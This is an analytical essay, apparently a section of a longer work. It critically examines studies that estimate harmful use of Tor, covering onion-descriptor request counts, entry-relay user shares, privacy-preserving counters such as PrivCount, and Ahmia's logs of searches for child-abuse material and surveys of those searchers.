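| Requests by abuse visitors, relative to others (*k*) | Abuse visitors as a share of onion-site users (*u*) |
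|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 29% |
| 80 | 5% |

Nobody has measured *k*, so the 80 per cent figure is compatible with abuse visitors being anything from a small minority to a large majority of the people visiting these sites. But even if abuse visitors each made, on average, ten times as many requests as other visitors, they would still be more than a quarter of those people.

Mathewson's argument about visiting many sites can explain a high total for a whole category, but not a high count for any one address. Somebody who visits forty abuse sites in an evening still makes only about one request for each. The busiest abuse site had twenty times as many requests as Silk Road 2, and that gap must come from more visitors, visitors who returned or restarted Tor more often, an unreliable server, or automated requests.

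Request counts also don't measure what a visit achieves. Owen and Savage say that whistle-blowing sites get a minuscule number of requests compared with abuse sites, and they are surely right. But a source who wants to pass documents to a newspaper may need to visit its onion site only once.

### Crawlers and floods

Some of the requests came from automated crawlers. After the 2014 talk, an audience member who handled abuse complaints for Tor2Web, a gateway that lets people read onion sites in an ordinary browser, said that child-protection agencies regularly crawl abuse sites for new images. This person said that the German and Italian agencies were crawling the same sites and that most other countries probably had an agency doing the same. Fabio Pietrosanti made the same point in the comments under Dingledine's statement. Pietrosanti had counted fewer than 13 abuse sites on Tor, assumed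 that 25 Western countries each ran a crawler around the clock, and was very confident that this explained the result.

Owen and Savage reply that a crawler would typically make one request per site per day, because it keeps the descriptor after fetching it. Even if every national police force crawled daily, their requests would be a tiny part of the total. Owen acknowledged in the talk that an agency with many servers might make one request a day from each.

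The figures for the busiest abuse site support Owen and Savage on this point. If 25 agencies produced all of its 168,152 daily requests, each would have to request the site's descriptor about 6,700 times a day, or once every 13 seconds. A program that starts a fresh Tor client for every page it fetches could do that, and a commenter on Mathewson's post suggested that police crawlers might work this way. But such crawlers would account for most of the requests only if many agencies were this careless and all concentrated on one site.

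Other kinds of automation are harder to rule out. Mathewson cited a bug report about a very large number of descriptor requests that did not seem to come from people and that the Tor developers couldn't explain. Someone might also have flooded the directory on purpose. Owen and Savage think this unlikely, since an attacker would have to disable all six relays holding a descriptor, and other relays would then replace them. They saw the popular abuse sites on several random days spread over the study, so a flood would have had to last for most of it, and none of their own relays went down or received far more requests than expected. This is evidence against a short attack, but a program could still have sent requests for months without overloading the relays.

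Gateways have the opposite effect. Tor2Web ran only a few Tor clients for all its visitors and reused descriptors, so a site that people mostly read through it would look less popular than it was. Whether this affected some categories of site more than others is unknown.

Owen was more cautious in the talk than in print. Asked what share of the requests came from people, Owen said they didn't know and warned that it was difficult to conclude from the graph that many people visited these sites. In the published report, Owen and Savage suggest that child abuse content is the most popular type on Tor's onion sites. The data better support the claim in *Empirical analysis of Tor hidden services* (Owenson and Savage, 2016) that clients requested abuse sites and botnet servers most often.

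Outsiders could not reanalyse the data, and Owen explained why in a mailing-list exchange, *HSDir Auth and onion descriptor scraping* (Kadianakis, 2014). By November 2014 the collection held 445,994 descriptors from about 70,000 services. Owen would not publish it because some operators might not want others to know that their service existed, but he offered it to Tor Project members with a legitimate research purpose. In the talk a month later, he said that the team would keep only aggregate figures and destroy the addresses. This protected the operators, but nobody could then check how much of the 80 per cent came from one site or how many requests went to sites that had closed.

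Other measurements offer some support. Owen said that Ivan Pustogarov, who worked with Biryukov and colleagues on the 2013 address collection, had also found abuse sites among the most requested. Owenson kept measuring, and by the time of the interview with Homeland Security Today estimated that abuse sites received about 40 per cent of visits on a given day and that around 40 of them were online at any time.

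The abuse share could have fallen from 80 to 40 per cent without any fall in abuse. If abuse sites get 80 of every 100 requests and requests for all other sites rise from 20 to 120, the abuse share halves but the number of abuse requests stays the same. Owenson mentioned several large police operations against abuse sites, which may well have reduced the number of abuse requests too. If one site received most of the requests in 2014, its closure alone might explain the change.

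### How new onion addresses ended the collection of lists

All of these counts relied on a weakness in the old onion protocol. An onion address was a shortened hash (a digital fingerprint) of the service's public key. The service's descriptor included that key so that clients could check the descriptor's signature. A directory operator could read the key in any descriptor and compute the address from it.

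The newer protocol, version 3, stopped directory operators from collecting addresses by this method, because there is no known way to derive a service's permanent key or address from the temporary key that now signs each descriptor. Tor dropped support for the old addresses in 2021. Before then, the Tor Project had begun to look for directory operators who were collecting addresses. According to Owenson and colleagues, it gave decoy onion addresses to selected relays and watched which addresses received visitors.

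A directory operator can still recognise and count requests for addresses obtained elsewhere. The operator can count requests for other addresses but cannot label them, so the researcher faces Dingledine's problem again.

Before the change took effect, Owenson and colleagues tested how much it would hide. They still had a list of onion sites gathered from directory relays, with the number of requests for each. They simulated a crawler that started with only the addresses posted on two Reddit forums and two link directories and followed links to find others. It reached 3,047 sites, or 44.6 per cent of the web sites on the full list. But those sites received 2,008,437 requests a day, or 98 per cent of the total, while the 3,786 sites it missed received 35,782.

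This helps anyone who wants to know what people visit, because operators who want customers have to advertise. The missing 2 per cent matters more for a study of harm. The most popular sites in it were botnet command servers, copies of the Debian operating system's website, and several child abuse sites. Owenson later spoke of child abuse communities that people could join only by invitation. The 98 per cent figure also dates from a time when operators could not keep an address off researchers' lists. Since then, operators who want privacy have had better reason to rely on keeping their addresses secret.

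The team also looked for a cheaper substitute for running relays by comparing each site's requests with the number of Reddit pages that mentioned it. The two were only weakly related, with mentions accounting for about 29 per cent of the variation in requests across 272 sites. Facebook's onion site had the most mentions, while a drug market and child abuse sites had the most requests.

### Counting users at the entry

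An entry relay sees each client's internet address, so its operator can count users instead of requests. Jardine, Lindner and Owenson (2020), in *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network cluster disproportionately in free countries*, used this to estimate what share of users connected to onion services and what share used Tor only to reach the ordinary web. They collected data from about 1 per cent of Tor's entry relays between 31 December 2018 and 18 August 2019 and identified each client's country.

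The operator of an entry relay cannot see which website or onion service a client is visiting, but can often tell that it is visiting an onion service. The client builds extra circuits to reach the service, and these produce a different traffic pattern from ordinary browsing.

On an average day in an average country, about 6.7 per cent of Tor users connected to onion services. The researchers grouped countries by their ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties. The figure was about 7.8 per cent in countries rated "free", 6.7 per cent in those rated "partly free" and 4.8 per cent in those rated "not free". The researchers assume that people use onion services disproportionately for illicit purposes, so they treat these percentages as estimates of likely malicious use.

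Because the share is so small, even a low error rate in sorting the clients can noticeably distort it. If the method counted 1 per cent of ordinary users as onion-service visitors and made no mistakes the other way, a measured share of 6.7 per cent would mean a true share of about 5.8 per cent. The Tor Project complained that the paper did not describe the method in enough detail for others to judge its accuracy.

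The figure is also a daily share, so it does not show how often each person visits onion sites. It would be 6.7 per cent if every Tor user visited an onion site one day in fifteen, and also if the same 6.7 per cent of users visited every day and nobody else ever did.

### An average of countries

The abstract gives the 6.7 per cent as a figure for "an average country/day". The paper's statement of significance turns it into a small fraction of "users globally". These are different quantities, as two invented countries show:

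| Country | Tor users a day | Of whom visit onion services | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallland | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| Bigland | 99,000 | 3,960 | 4% |
| Average of the two countries | | | 12% |
| All users together | 100,000 | 4,160 | 4.2% |

The average of the countries' shares is nearly three times the share among all users, because the 1,000 people in Smallland count for as much as the 99,000 in Bigland. If the bigger country had the higher share, the average would be too low.

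The published results suggest that the researchers did not weight countries by their number of users. Freedom House's 2019 edition rated 86 countries free, 59 partly free and 50 not free. If each country counts once, the average across the three groups is (86 × 7.8 + 59 × 6.7 + 50 × 4.8) / 195, or 6.7 per cent. A weighted average could match the published figure by coincidence, but an unweighted one fits the wording and the arithmetic more naturally.

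It is hard to say whether weighting countries by their number of users would raise or lower the average share. In *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?*, Lindner describes a cluster of small, mostly free countries, including New Zealand and Liechtenstein, whose unusually high shares pull the country average up. Iran, Russia and China are among the countries with the most Tor users and have low shares, so weighting by users would tend to lower the figure. But the United States, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands also have very many users, and their shares are somewhat above average. The researchers' own counts for each country would settle the question.

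Small countries are also hard to measure. If a country has 500 Tor users a day, 1 per cent of the entry relays will serve about five of them, so the day's share can only be a multiple of 20 per cent. A client also keeps the same entry relay for weeks or months, so the researchers may have been watching the same five people for much of that time. One frequent visitor to drug markets could then raise the whole country's figure. These errors partly cancel out across many countries, but they make the ranking of individual small countries unreliable.

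In countries such as China and Iran, where the government blocks the public relays, people can connect through bridges, which are entry points that Tor leaves off its public list. A bridge replaces the ordinary entry relay, so a study of ordinary entry relays doesn't count those users. People who need a bridge are mostly trying to get past censorship, so leaving them out probably makes the onion share in such countries look too high.

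### Onion use as a stand-in for harm

Even a correctly weighted 6.7 per cent would be the share of people who visit onion services, and the researchers want the share who do harm. Let *h* be the fraction of users who visit onion services, *q*₁ the fraction of those who use Tor harmfully, and *q*₀ the harmful fraction of everybody else. Then:

harmful share = *h* × *q*₁ + (1 − *h*) × *q*₀

Reading 6.7 per cent as the harmful share amounts to setting *q*₁ to 100 per cent and *q*₀ to zero. With *h* fixed at 6.7 per cent, other values give these results:

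| | *q*₀ = 0 | *q*₀ = 1% | *q*₀ = 5% | *q*₀ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *q*₁ = 20% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| *q*₁ = 50% | 3.4% | 4.3% | 8.0% | 12.7% |
| *q*₁ = 100% | 6.7% | 7.6% | 11.4% | 16.0% |

The Tor Project objected that the researchers had wrongly classed all onion traffic as illicit and all traffic to the ordinary web as licit. It noted that Facebook, the *New York Times* and the BBC run onion sites, as do whistle-blowing platforms and email services. Somebody who reads a BBC article through Tor counts towards the 6.7 per cent only if they use the BBC's onion site rather than its ordinary website.

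The authors had anticipated this, and Lindner writes that they went to great pains to acknowledge that onion sites are not all harmful and that the ordinary web is not all beneficial. But Lindner thinks one would have to be "willfully naïve" to deny that most onion traffic goes to content that is bad for society. The evidence for that is the kind of request count that began with Owen and Savage. However, *q*₁ is a share of users, and if a small group of abuse visitors makes most of the requests, most onion *traffic* could be harmful even though most onion *users* are not. Among illegal uses of these sites, Lindner cares much less about adults buying marijuana than about weapons, malware or child abuse material.

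The harmful share depends far more on *q*₀ than on *q*₁, because *q*₀ applies to more than 93 per cent of users. Most of the attention nevertheless went to the dispute over *q*₁. Raising *q*₀ by one percentage point adds 0.93 points to the harmful share, while raising *q*₁ by one point adds only 0.07, so an error in *q*₀ changes the estimate about fourteen times as much as an equal error in *q*₁. If one in twenty of the people who use Tor for the ordinary web do so to defraud, harass or break into systems, they add 4.7 points to the harmful share.

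*q*₀ is almost certainly above zero. Criminals can use Tor without an onion service to log in to stolen accounts, scan websites for weaknesses or post threats. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from attack, reported in *The Trouble with Tor* that 94 per cent of the requests it saw coming from Tor were malicious. By malicious, it meant automated requests designed to harm its customers, not visits to controversial content. Cloudflare sells protection against such requests and decides which ones count as malicious, but it sees a great deal of traffic.

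Cloudflare's figure of 94 per cent cannot be put directly into the formula, because it is a share of requests and *q*₀ is a share of users. Suppose that 990 people each send 50 ordinary requests a day and that 10 attackers run programs that send 77,550 each. Malicious requests then make up 94 per cent of the total, but *q*₀ is 1 per cent. Cloudflare's figure therefore shows that harm on the ordinary web is not negligible, but it cannot be used to choose between the columns of the table.

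Some of the press coverage again mistook the unit being counted. Inverse reported in *peel back the layers* that in free countries 7.8 per cent of users' Tor browsing "was considered illicit". Jardine and colleagues had counted people who connected to an onion service, so a person who spends five minutes on an onion site and six hours on the ordinary web counts as one onion user.

### Free and unfree countries

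The comparison between countries is more reliable than the overall level. An error that affects every country equally, such as treating all onion users as harmful, would change all three group figures but not their order. The result is also plausible, since people whose governments block news sites have a reason to use Tor for the ordinary web.

A country can have a lower share of onion-service users without having less harm. Suppose a free country has 1,000 Tor users, of whom 78, or 7.8 per cent, visit onion services. An unfree country has the same 78 onion visitors and 922 other users, plus 625 people who use Tor to read blocked newspapers. Its share is 78 out of 1,625, or 4.8 per cent. The share is lower only because more people use Tor beneficially, and the number who might be doing harm is the same. Lindner similarly writes that people under repressive governments enjoy a disproportionate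 share of the benefits.

The paper's title goes further and places the potential harms in free countries, and the researchers suggest that the countries hosting most of Tor's infrastructure plausibly suffer disproportionately. But their data show only where the users are. Someone in Russia who buys malware on an onion site may use it against a hospital in Germany, and the children in abuse images may live in neither the viewer's country nor the site operator's. Researchers would need records of victims to find out where the harm occurs, and relays cannot supply them.

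## Private counting across relays

Owen's team collected a list of onion addresses too sensitive to publish, and earlier researchers were heavily criticized for recording traffic at their own relays. Two newer tools let researchers count what passes through Tor without creating such a record. PrivCount adds up events across several relays, and private set-union cardinality counts distinct items, such as users' internet addresses. Both work well for totals, but they can count harmful use only at destinations that somebody has already listed.

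### Counters that nobody can read

Jansen and Johnson (2016), in *Safely Measuring Tor*, divide the work of PrivCount among three kinds of computer. A data collector runs beside each measuring relay and counts events there. Several share keepers, run by different people, hold random numbers that hide the counts. A tally server combines everything at the end. A day's measurement goes as follows:

1. The researchers decide what to count, and each data collector sets up a counter for it.
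2. The data collector draws a little random noise and one large random number for each share keeper. It starts the counter at the sum of these, sends each share keeper its number in encrypted form, and erases its own copies.
3. Whenever the relay handles an event of the chosen kind, the data collector adds one to the counter.
4. At the end of the day, each data collector sends its counter to the tally server. Each share keeper adds up the random numbers it received and sends only the sum.
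5. The tally server adds the counters together and subtracts the share keepers' sums. The random numbers cancel, leaving the true total plus the noise.

This invented example has two relays and two share keepers. The arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, as a clock does at twelve, so 412 plus 650 is 62.

| | Relay A | Relay B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 3 | −5 | −2 |
| Random number for keeper 1 | 412 | 650 | 62 |
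| Random number for keeper 2 | 871 | 208 | 79 |
| Counter at the start | 286 | 853 | |
| Events during the day | 40 | 25 | 65 |
| Counter at the end | 326 | 878 | 204 |

The tally server takes 204, subtracts 62 and 79, and publishes 63. The true count was 65. Police who seized relay A's computer in the evening would find the number 326, but without the random numbers they could learn nothing from it about the 40 events. The tally server could work out a single relay's count only if every share keeper conspired with it. In Jansen and Johnson's measurement, which six contributors in four countries ran across seven relays, web traffic made up 91 per cent of the data leaving Tor, up from 42 per cent in a 2010 study.

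Because only the counters are kept, researchers can't go back to the data with a new question. A researcher who counts visits to drug markets and later wants to know about weapons has to take a new measurement.

The arithmetic also doesn't check whether a relay counted honestly. If relay B's operator had secretly added 500, the published total would have been 563. Mani and Sherr point out in *HisTorε* that a single malicious relay can push a PrivCount total to any value. In their alternative, each relay reports only which of several ranges its count falls into, and the encryption prevents it from adding more than one to any range. The risk from dishonest relays is small when researchers run all the relays themselves, but it would be large if thousands of volunteers took part.

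### How much the noise hides

An exact total can reveal one person's activity. If a relay reports 41 visitors to a site and an investigator can account for 40 of them, the investigator learns that there was one more. The noise in PrivCount prevents this by providing differential privacy, a guarantee that a published figure would have been almost as likely if any one person had behaved differently.

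Let *M* be the procedure that turns a day's traffic into a published figure, and let *D*₁ and *D*₂ be two versions of the day that differ only in what one user did. For every set *S* of possible figures:

Pr[*M*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*] + δ

One user's behaviour can raise the probability of a result to at most *e*^ε times what it would otherwise be, plus a small allowance δ. Smaller values of ε and δ give more privacy but need more noise. Both 2018 studies described below set ε to 0.3, which makes the factor about 1.35. If an investigator had thought there was a 10 per cent chance that a certain person used Tor that day, seeing the published figure could raise that estimate to about 13 per cent, ignoring δ.

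The definition doesn't specify how much activity counts as "what one user did". One person could in theory produce most of the traffic at a relay, and hiding that much activity would take enough noise to swamp every count. PrivCount therefore protects only a limited amount of each user's activity in a given period. The researchers set these limits, called action bounds. In *Inside Job*, Jansen, Juarez and colleagues set the daily bound at 24 connections to onion services. They found that three-quarters of onion sites needed four connections or fewer, so the bound covers someone who opens one such site every ten minutes for an hour.

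Someone who makes ten times as many connections still has some protection, but their ε rises to roughly 3 and the factor to about 20. The heaviest users, including automated crawlers and people who spend all day on onion sites, are therefore the least protected. Raising the bounds would protect them better but add more noise to every count.

The noise also doesn't shrink when a count is small. An error of 600 hardly affects a total of 30 million, but makes a total of 700 almost useless.

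### Counting distinct users

PrivCount can't count distinct people, because someone who connects through two measuring relays is counted twice. *Accountable Private Set Cardinality for Distributed Measurement* (Fenske, Mani and colleagues, 2022) describes a protocol that removes these duplicates without revealing the addresses. The resulting count is called the "set-union cardinality", which means the number of different items across several lists.

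Each relay keeps a long table of slots whose contents look random. When a client connects, the relay applies a hash function to the client's internet address, which always gives the same slot for the same address, and marks that slot. A repeat visit, to the same relay or another, marks the same slot and doesn't change the final count. At the end, a few computers run by different parties combine the tables in encrypted form. They add dummy slots as noise, and each party shuffles and re-encrypts the table so that nobody can trace a slot back to an address. After that, they jointly decrypt the table and count the marked slots. Two addresses occasionally share a slot, but a long table makes this rare and researchers can correct for it.

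The dummy slots work like coin tosses, each marked with a probability of one half. If each user can change the count by at most one, the number of tosses *n* must satisfy:

*n* ≥ 64 ln(2/δ) / ε²

With ε at 0.3 and δ at one in a thousand, this comes to about 5,400 tosses. On average 2,700 of them mark a slot, and the researchers subtract that number. The remaining error has a standard deviation of about 37, which is trivial for a count of 300,000 addresses but not for a count of 50.

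### What the 2018 measurements found

Mani and colleagues used both tools in the first half of 2018 on 16 relays with about 3.5 per cent of Tor's bandwidth. The relays' share of exit capacity, the relevant measure for traffic to ordinary websites, was lower and varied from day to day. Their estimate of 2.1 billion streams a day came from 1.5 per cent of exit capacity, so they scaled up the count by a factor of 67, which multiplied any errors by the same factor. The margin of 0.4 billion corresponds to only 6 million streams at the relays.

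Streams are a poor measure of visits because one web page may open dozens of them. The researchers therefore also counted only the first stream on each circuit, which normally goes to the site whose address the user entered. They saw about 2.2 million first streams in a day with 2.2 per cent of exit capacity, which implies about 100 million across Tor. A harmful share calculated from all streams would have a denominator about twenty times as large as one calculated from first streams.

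About 40 per cent of the first streams went to torproject.org, which suggests that they came more from software checking in than from people reading the site. About 10 per cent went to Amazon's site, and about 80 per cent went to domains on a list of the million most popular websites. Most Tor traffic therefore goes to well-known sites, but it isn't necessarily harmless, because the counters don't distinguish a fraudster logging in to a stolen Amazon account from somebody buying a book.

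For onion services, 90.9 per cent of descriptor requests failed. About 57 per cent of the successful ones were for addresses in a public index. So 91 of every 1,000 requests succeeded, about 52 for indexed addresses and about 39 for unindexed ones.

The last group makes the share of harmful use uncertain. If Owen and Savage's 80 per cent held for the indexed addresses, abuse could account for anywhere from 46 to 89 per cent of all successful requests. Owenson and colleagues had found that a crawler could reach sites that received 98 per cent of requests. That would make the range much narrower, but their figure leaves out services other than websites, which clients also request.

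As categories get finer, many counts soon become too small to distinguish from the noise. To learn where users connect from, Mani and colleagues counted connections from each of 59,597 autonomous systems, which are networks run by a single operator, such as an internet provider. Over four days, they could distinguish only 1,653 systems' counts from zero on at least one day. The other 97 per cent were consistent with no connections. The researchers then repeated the measurement with the 1,653 systems alone.

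### Two million users or eight million

The most widely noticed result was that Tor had about 8 million users a day, four times the 2 million that the Tor Project then reported. The difference affects any estimate of the share of users who use Tor for harm. If 100,000 people used Tor to visit abuse sites, they would be 5 per cent of 2 million users but 1.25 per cent of 8 million.

The two methods count different things. The official figure comes from the requests that clients send to update their list of relays, according to the Tor Project's *Reproducible Metrics*. A client that runs all day makes about 15 such requests, but many run for less time, so the Tor Project chose 10 as the average and divides the total by that. It describes the result as an average number of concurrent users and says it can't tell how many distinct users there are. Mani and colleagues instead counted distinct internet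 addresses over a day. Eight million people who each spend six hours online would average two million at any moment, so both figures could be right.

That explanation doesn't fit every measurement. In 2016, Jansen and Johnson estimated that 710,000 users were connected in an average ten minutes, when the official figure was 1.75 million. The two should have been much closer if the official figure measured people online at the same time. People who start Tor for short sessions may request the list more often per hour than the formula assumes. In that case, the official figure would be too high for concurrent users and too low for daily ones.

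The figure of 8 million also depends on an assumption about how many entry relays each client contacts. A client normally sends its traffic through one entry relay but may contact others for information about the network, and each extra contact gives the researchers another chance to see its address. If clients contact *g* entry relays and the researchers run a fraction *f* of the entry capacity, they see a client with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*g*. If they run 1.2 per cent of the capacity and record 300,000 addresses, the estimate for all of Tor is 25 million with *g* = 1, 8.4 million with *g* = 3 and 5.1 million with *g* = 5. The number of addresses also differs from the number of people, because a phone may change its address several times a day and a household may share one.

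The Tor developers discussed the discrepancy in *Assess methodology for modern privcount Tor user counts*, a Tor Project ticket opened in 2018. The ticket says that 8 million users would be "wildly more attractive" to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and would help in negotiating funding. The developers disagreed about what their own figure meant. irl called it a count of concurrent users, while arma (Roger Dingledine) understood it as everybody who had been online at some point that day. teor, a Tor developer and co-author of the 2018 study, wrote that Tor would not adopt the distinct count because it needed an entirely different protocol that took about 24 hours to produce a total. teor suggested measuring how often each client actually requests the list, but noted that relays would then have to hold internet addresses in memory.

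The Tor Project planned to build the simpler tool, PrivCount, into its relays. In *Privacy-Preserving Statistics with Privcount in Tor (Shamir version)*, Mathewson, Wilson-Brown and Johnson (2017) proposed a version that could still produce a total if some of the computers holding the secret shares crashed. The developers accepted the proposal in June 2018 (*Mark prop288 as accepted*). By mid-2019, the ticket for a first working version, *PrivCount proof of concept with existing statistics*, had no owner or sponsor. The proposal now has the status "Reserve", which the Tor Project uses for ideas it isn't planning to build but may return to.

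The Tor Project therefore still calculates its official user figures by counting requests and dividing by ten. Its *Users* page lists 1,368,850 direct users a day in the United States, or 20.62 per cent of the total, which implies about 6.6 million worldwide. This doesn't confirm the 2018 estimate, because it comes from a later period and uses the older method. The same table lists 250,748 users in Finland, which is more than in India and over 4 per cent of the Finnish population. Many of these are probably programs on rented servers, so even a precise count of clients could be a poor estimate of how many people use Tor.

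### One site among all onion traffic

Jansen and colleagues tested whether researchers could measure the popularity of an onion site from middle relays, which have access to neither the user's address nor the destination. They trained classifiers to recognise a site by the timing and number of encrypted messages sent when somebody loads it, a technique called website fingerprinting. They connected the classifiers to PrivCount on 17 relays and looked for visits to one well-known social network.

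The researchers chose that site because it ran an onion service without hiding its location, which showed that it didn't need anonymity. They could also check the answer, because the site connected directly to the rendezvous relay, which could recognise its internet address. In 24 hours they counted 718 such connections, plus or minus 92 per cent, among about 137,000 connections from onion services. The site's share was 0.52 per cent, with an interval of about 0.04 to 1.0 per cent.

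The fingerprinting estimate was far less precise, at ten visits with a margin of 1,200 per cent, or a range from minus 110 to 130. Negative results are possible because the noise can be negative. The researchers had examined only 12 per cent of circuits, to reduce the load on their computers, but had added the full amount of noise.

False alarms would have been a problem even without the noise. In laboratory tests, the classifier detected 40 per cent of visits to the social network and wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of other visits. If 520 of 100,000 visits are to the social network, it flags 208 of them along with 597 visits to other sites, so about three-quarters of the flags are wrong. Jansen and colleagues concluded that the false-alarm rate would have to fall by a factor of up to 100. The classifier mistook several other pages for the social network, including a pornography site, a hacking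 page and the download page for SecureDrop, software that newspapers use to receive documents from whistle-blowers, probably because they were similar in size.

One solid result from the study is that onion services accounted for only about 1.2 to 1.5 per cent of circuits. This is compatible with Jardine and colleagues' estimate that 6.7 per cent of users visit onion services on a given day, because most of those users' circuits may go to the ordinary web.

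### How long onion services last

Private counting can also describe onion services without identifying them. In *A Privacy-Preserving Longevity Study of Tor's Hidden Services* (2019), Sanatinia, Park and colleagues ran 80 of Tor's roughly 3,000 directory relays for 180 days. Each relay stored a hash of every onion address it received, with an encrypted count of the days it had seen that address. Three teams each held part of the decryption key. At the end they combined the counts, shuffled them to separate them from the hashes, and decrypted only the shuffled list.

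The relays recorded 317,090 services. The researchers estimate that half lasted ten days or less and 80 per cent less than a month. The estimates for individual services are rough because, even with twice as many relays as Owen and Savage, the researchers had only about a 15 per cent chance of seeing a particular service on a given day. Very short-lived services are therefore probably even more common than they appear in the raw counts.

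Sanatinia and colleagues suggest that a short lifetime could indicate a harmful onion service, because short-lived services are less likely to be legitimate and may, for example, belong to ransomware. But they also mention OnionShare, a file-sharing program that creates a new onion address for each transfer and discards it afterwards. A journalist who receives files from a source in ten OnionShare transfers adds ten short-lived services to the count. Nobody can estimate the harmful share from lifetimes without knowing what the services contained.

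### Harmful visits without harmful users

These tools could measure harm more directly if the relays were given a list of known harmful destinations. Exit relays could match ordinary domains against a list of phishing sites, and directory relays could match descriptor requests against known abuse sites. PrivCount would then publish the total for each category, and no relay would need to keep a log.

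The noise would limit such a count to large categories. In the social network study, the relays had only 0.87 per cent of Tor's rendezvous capacity, so the margin of about 660 connections at the relays corresponds to roughly 76,000 a day across the network. At those settings, a site with fewer connections than that would be hard to distinguish from one with none. Descriptor requests are only roughly comparable to connections, but the busiest abuse site that Owen and Savage observed, with 168,152 requests a day, might just have been measurable, while Silk Road 2, with 8,067, would not have been. A single counter for all drug markets would work better than one for each market, but it would need a higher action bound because one buyer may visit several markets in a day.

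Even with perfect lists and little noise, the counts would give only a share of requests or connections. Counting the distinct people who visit abuse sites would require linking users to destinations, which Tor is built to prevent. Researchers could try to recognise listed sites by their traffic patterns at the entry relay, but they would then handle the IP addresses of people they suspected of visiting abuse sites. At the error rates reported in *Inside Job*, most of those suspicions could be wrong.

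## Search logs, questionnaires and traces of beneficial use on Tor

Relay operators can count connections, but they can't tell why people use Tor. Researchers have looked for those reasons in queries to a search engine for onion sites, questionnaire answers, and Tor users' edits to Wikipedia. These records reveal more about people's reasons than relay counts do, but each comes from a small, unusual group of Tor users.

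### Searches for onion sites

Nurmi, who created the search engine Ahmia, and colleagues analysed all 238,794,231 queries entered there between February 2018 and February 2023. To find out how many visits involved a search for CSAM, they had to group the queries by visit without using internet addresses or cookies. When somebody types a new query on a results page, the browser also sends that page's address, which contains the previous query. The researchers used this to link each query to the one before it, and assumed that people enter a new query within five minutes of the last.

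This gave them 110,133,715 search sessions. They labelled a session as seeking CSAM if at least one query contained a phrase that refers only to sexual material involving children. By this test, 12,270,042 sessions, or 11.1 per cent, sought CSAM, while 32.5 per cent contained a sexual phrase of some kind.

Only 6.7 per cent of queries sought CSAM. The share of sessions was higher because a session with seven queries, one of them for CSAM, counts as one harmful session out of one but one harmful query out of seven. Tampere University confused the two measures when it announced that 11 per cent of "search queries on Tor" sought CSAM, and it also treated one search engine as the whole network.

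The 11.1 per cent figure probably understates the share of Ahmia's sessions that sought CSAM, because many people use vaguer wording, and Nurmi and colleagues counted those sessions only as sexual. If half of the remaining sexual sessions also sought CSAM, the share would be nearly 22 per cent. Some explicit queries have other motives, but the researchers found only a few hundred from people who wanted to stop viewing CSAM or were worried about their sexual interest in children.

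The 11.1 per cent figure is also a share of sessions, not people. Someone who returns after ten minutes starts a new session, so someone who searched every day for the five years would count about 1,800 times. The share of people who searched for CSAM could therefore be well above or below 11.1 per cent.

Ahmia already removed the CSAM sites it detected and directed people who searched for CSAM to sources of help, so the researchers had expected few such searches. Yet 25 of the 100 most common queries in January 2023 sought CSAM. Of the 26 most visited Tor search engines, 21 returned CSAM and four promoted it. People looking for CSAM have good reason to prefer those engines, so the share of searches seeking it may well be higher there.

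Later figures from Ahmia show how much a search engine's policy may affect the result. In November 2023 Nurmi decided to filter all sexual searches, including legal ones. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (2026) reports that CSAM searches on Ahmia fell by 57.7 per cent between 2017 and 2024 while total searches doubled, so the CSAM share fell by nearly four-fifths. The paper credits Ahmia's interventions, but the logs can't show how many people stopped looking for CSAM and how many switched to another search engine.

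These logs don't include people who already know the address they want, such as a regular visitor to an abuse forum or a source who gets a newspaper's onion address from its ordinary website. They also don't include people who use Tor only for the ordinary web, who are the great majority of its users on any given day. The 11.1 per cent is a good estimate of explicit demand on Ahmia, but nobody knows how to convert it into a share of Tor users.

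### Questions for people who searched for CSAM

Three search engines, including Ahmia, also invited anyone who searched for CSAM using one of 179 phrases to complete an anonymous questionnaire. It had 32 questions, took 15 to 20 minutes and was available in 21 languages. It drew 11,470 responses between May 2021 and February 2023.

About 65 per cent of those who answered the relevant question had first seen CSAM before they were 18, and half had first seen it by accident. About 48 per cent wanted to stop and 62 per cent had tried. Only 14 per cent had sought help, and nearly three-quarters of those had failed to get any.

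These figures can't be used to estimate the harmful share of Tor use, because the researchers invited only people who had already searched for CSAM. They may also not describe that group accurately. If CSAM sessions on Ahmia came at a steady rate, there were about 4.5 million of them while the questionnaire was running, or roughly 400 for every response. One person could respond several times. Protect Children, the charity that ran the survey, describes the total of 11,470 as the number of times people completed it, but many responses were partial, and only 7,013 include an answer about seeking help.

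Nurmi and colleagues call the respondents a convenience sample and warn that they don't represent all CSAM users. The questionnaire's title, "Help us to help you", probably appealed most to people who wanted help. If people who wanted to stop were twice as likely to answer as the others, their true share would be 32 per cent instead of 48. If they were five times as likely, it would be 16 per cent. Even 16 per cent would justify offering help, since showing a link to everybody who searches takes little effort.

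### Volunteers from Tor's own community

A survey of Tor users in general produced very different results. For *How Do Tor Users Interact With Onion Services?* (2018), Winter, Dutkowska-Żuk and colleagues interviewed 17 people and then ran an online survey in August and September 2017. They received 828 responses and kept 517, after dropping people who didn't finish or who failed more than two of four questions meant to catch careless answers.

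Respondents could give several reasons for using onion services, and the most common were additional anonymity (71 per cent) and additional security (62 per cent). Some 27 per cent were curious about the dark web. Many used onion services for chat, file sharing or reaching their own computers remotely. One interviewee used an onion service to share material with anonymous reviewers of academic papers, so that the university's website could not identify them. Hardly anybody reported committing a crime, though one respondent admitted to pirating e-books.

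How the researchers recruited respondents explains much of this. They advertised the survey on the Tor Project's blog and Twitter account, a Princeton University blog and three Reddit forums. Of the respondents, 85 per cent were men, most were under 36, and 39 per cent had set up an onion service. Judging by how often they said they used onion services, about 27 per cent would use one on an average day, four times the 6.7 per cent that Jardine and colleagues estimated for Tor users.

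People who use Tor for crime have little reason to answer a university's questions about it, and those who do answer can leave the crime out. Winter, Edmundson and colleagues acknowledge in *Demystifying The Dark Web*, a blog post about the survey, that their volunteers may not represent people who use onion services for illicit purposes. The reasons respondents gave are also compatible with almost any activity. Drug buyers and whistle-blowers both want anonymity, and the 47 per cent who said onion services were the only way to reach content they enjoyed could have meant banned books or something much more harmful.

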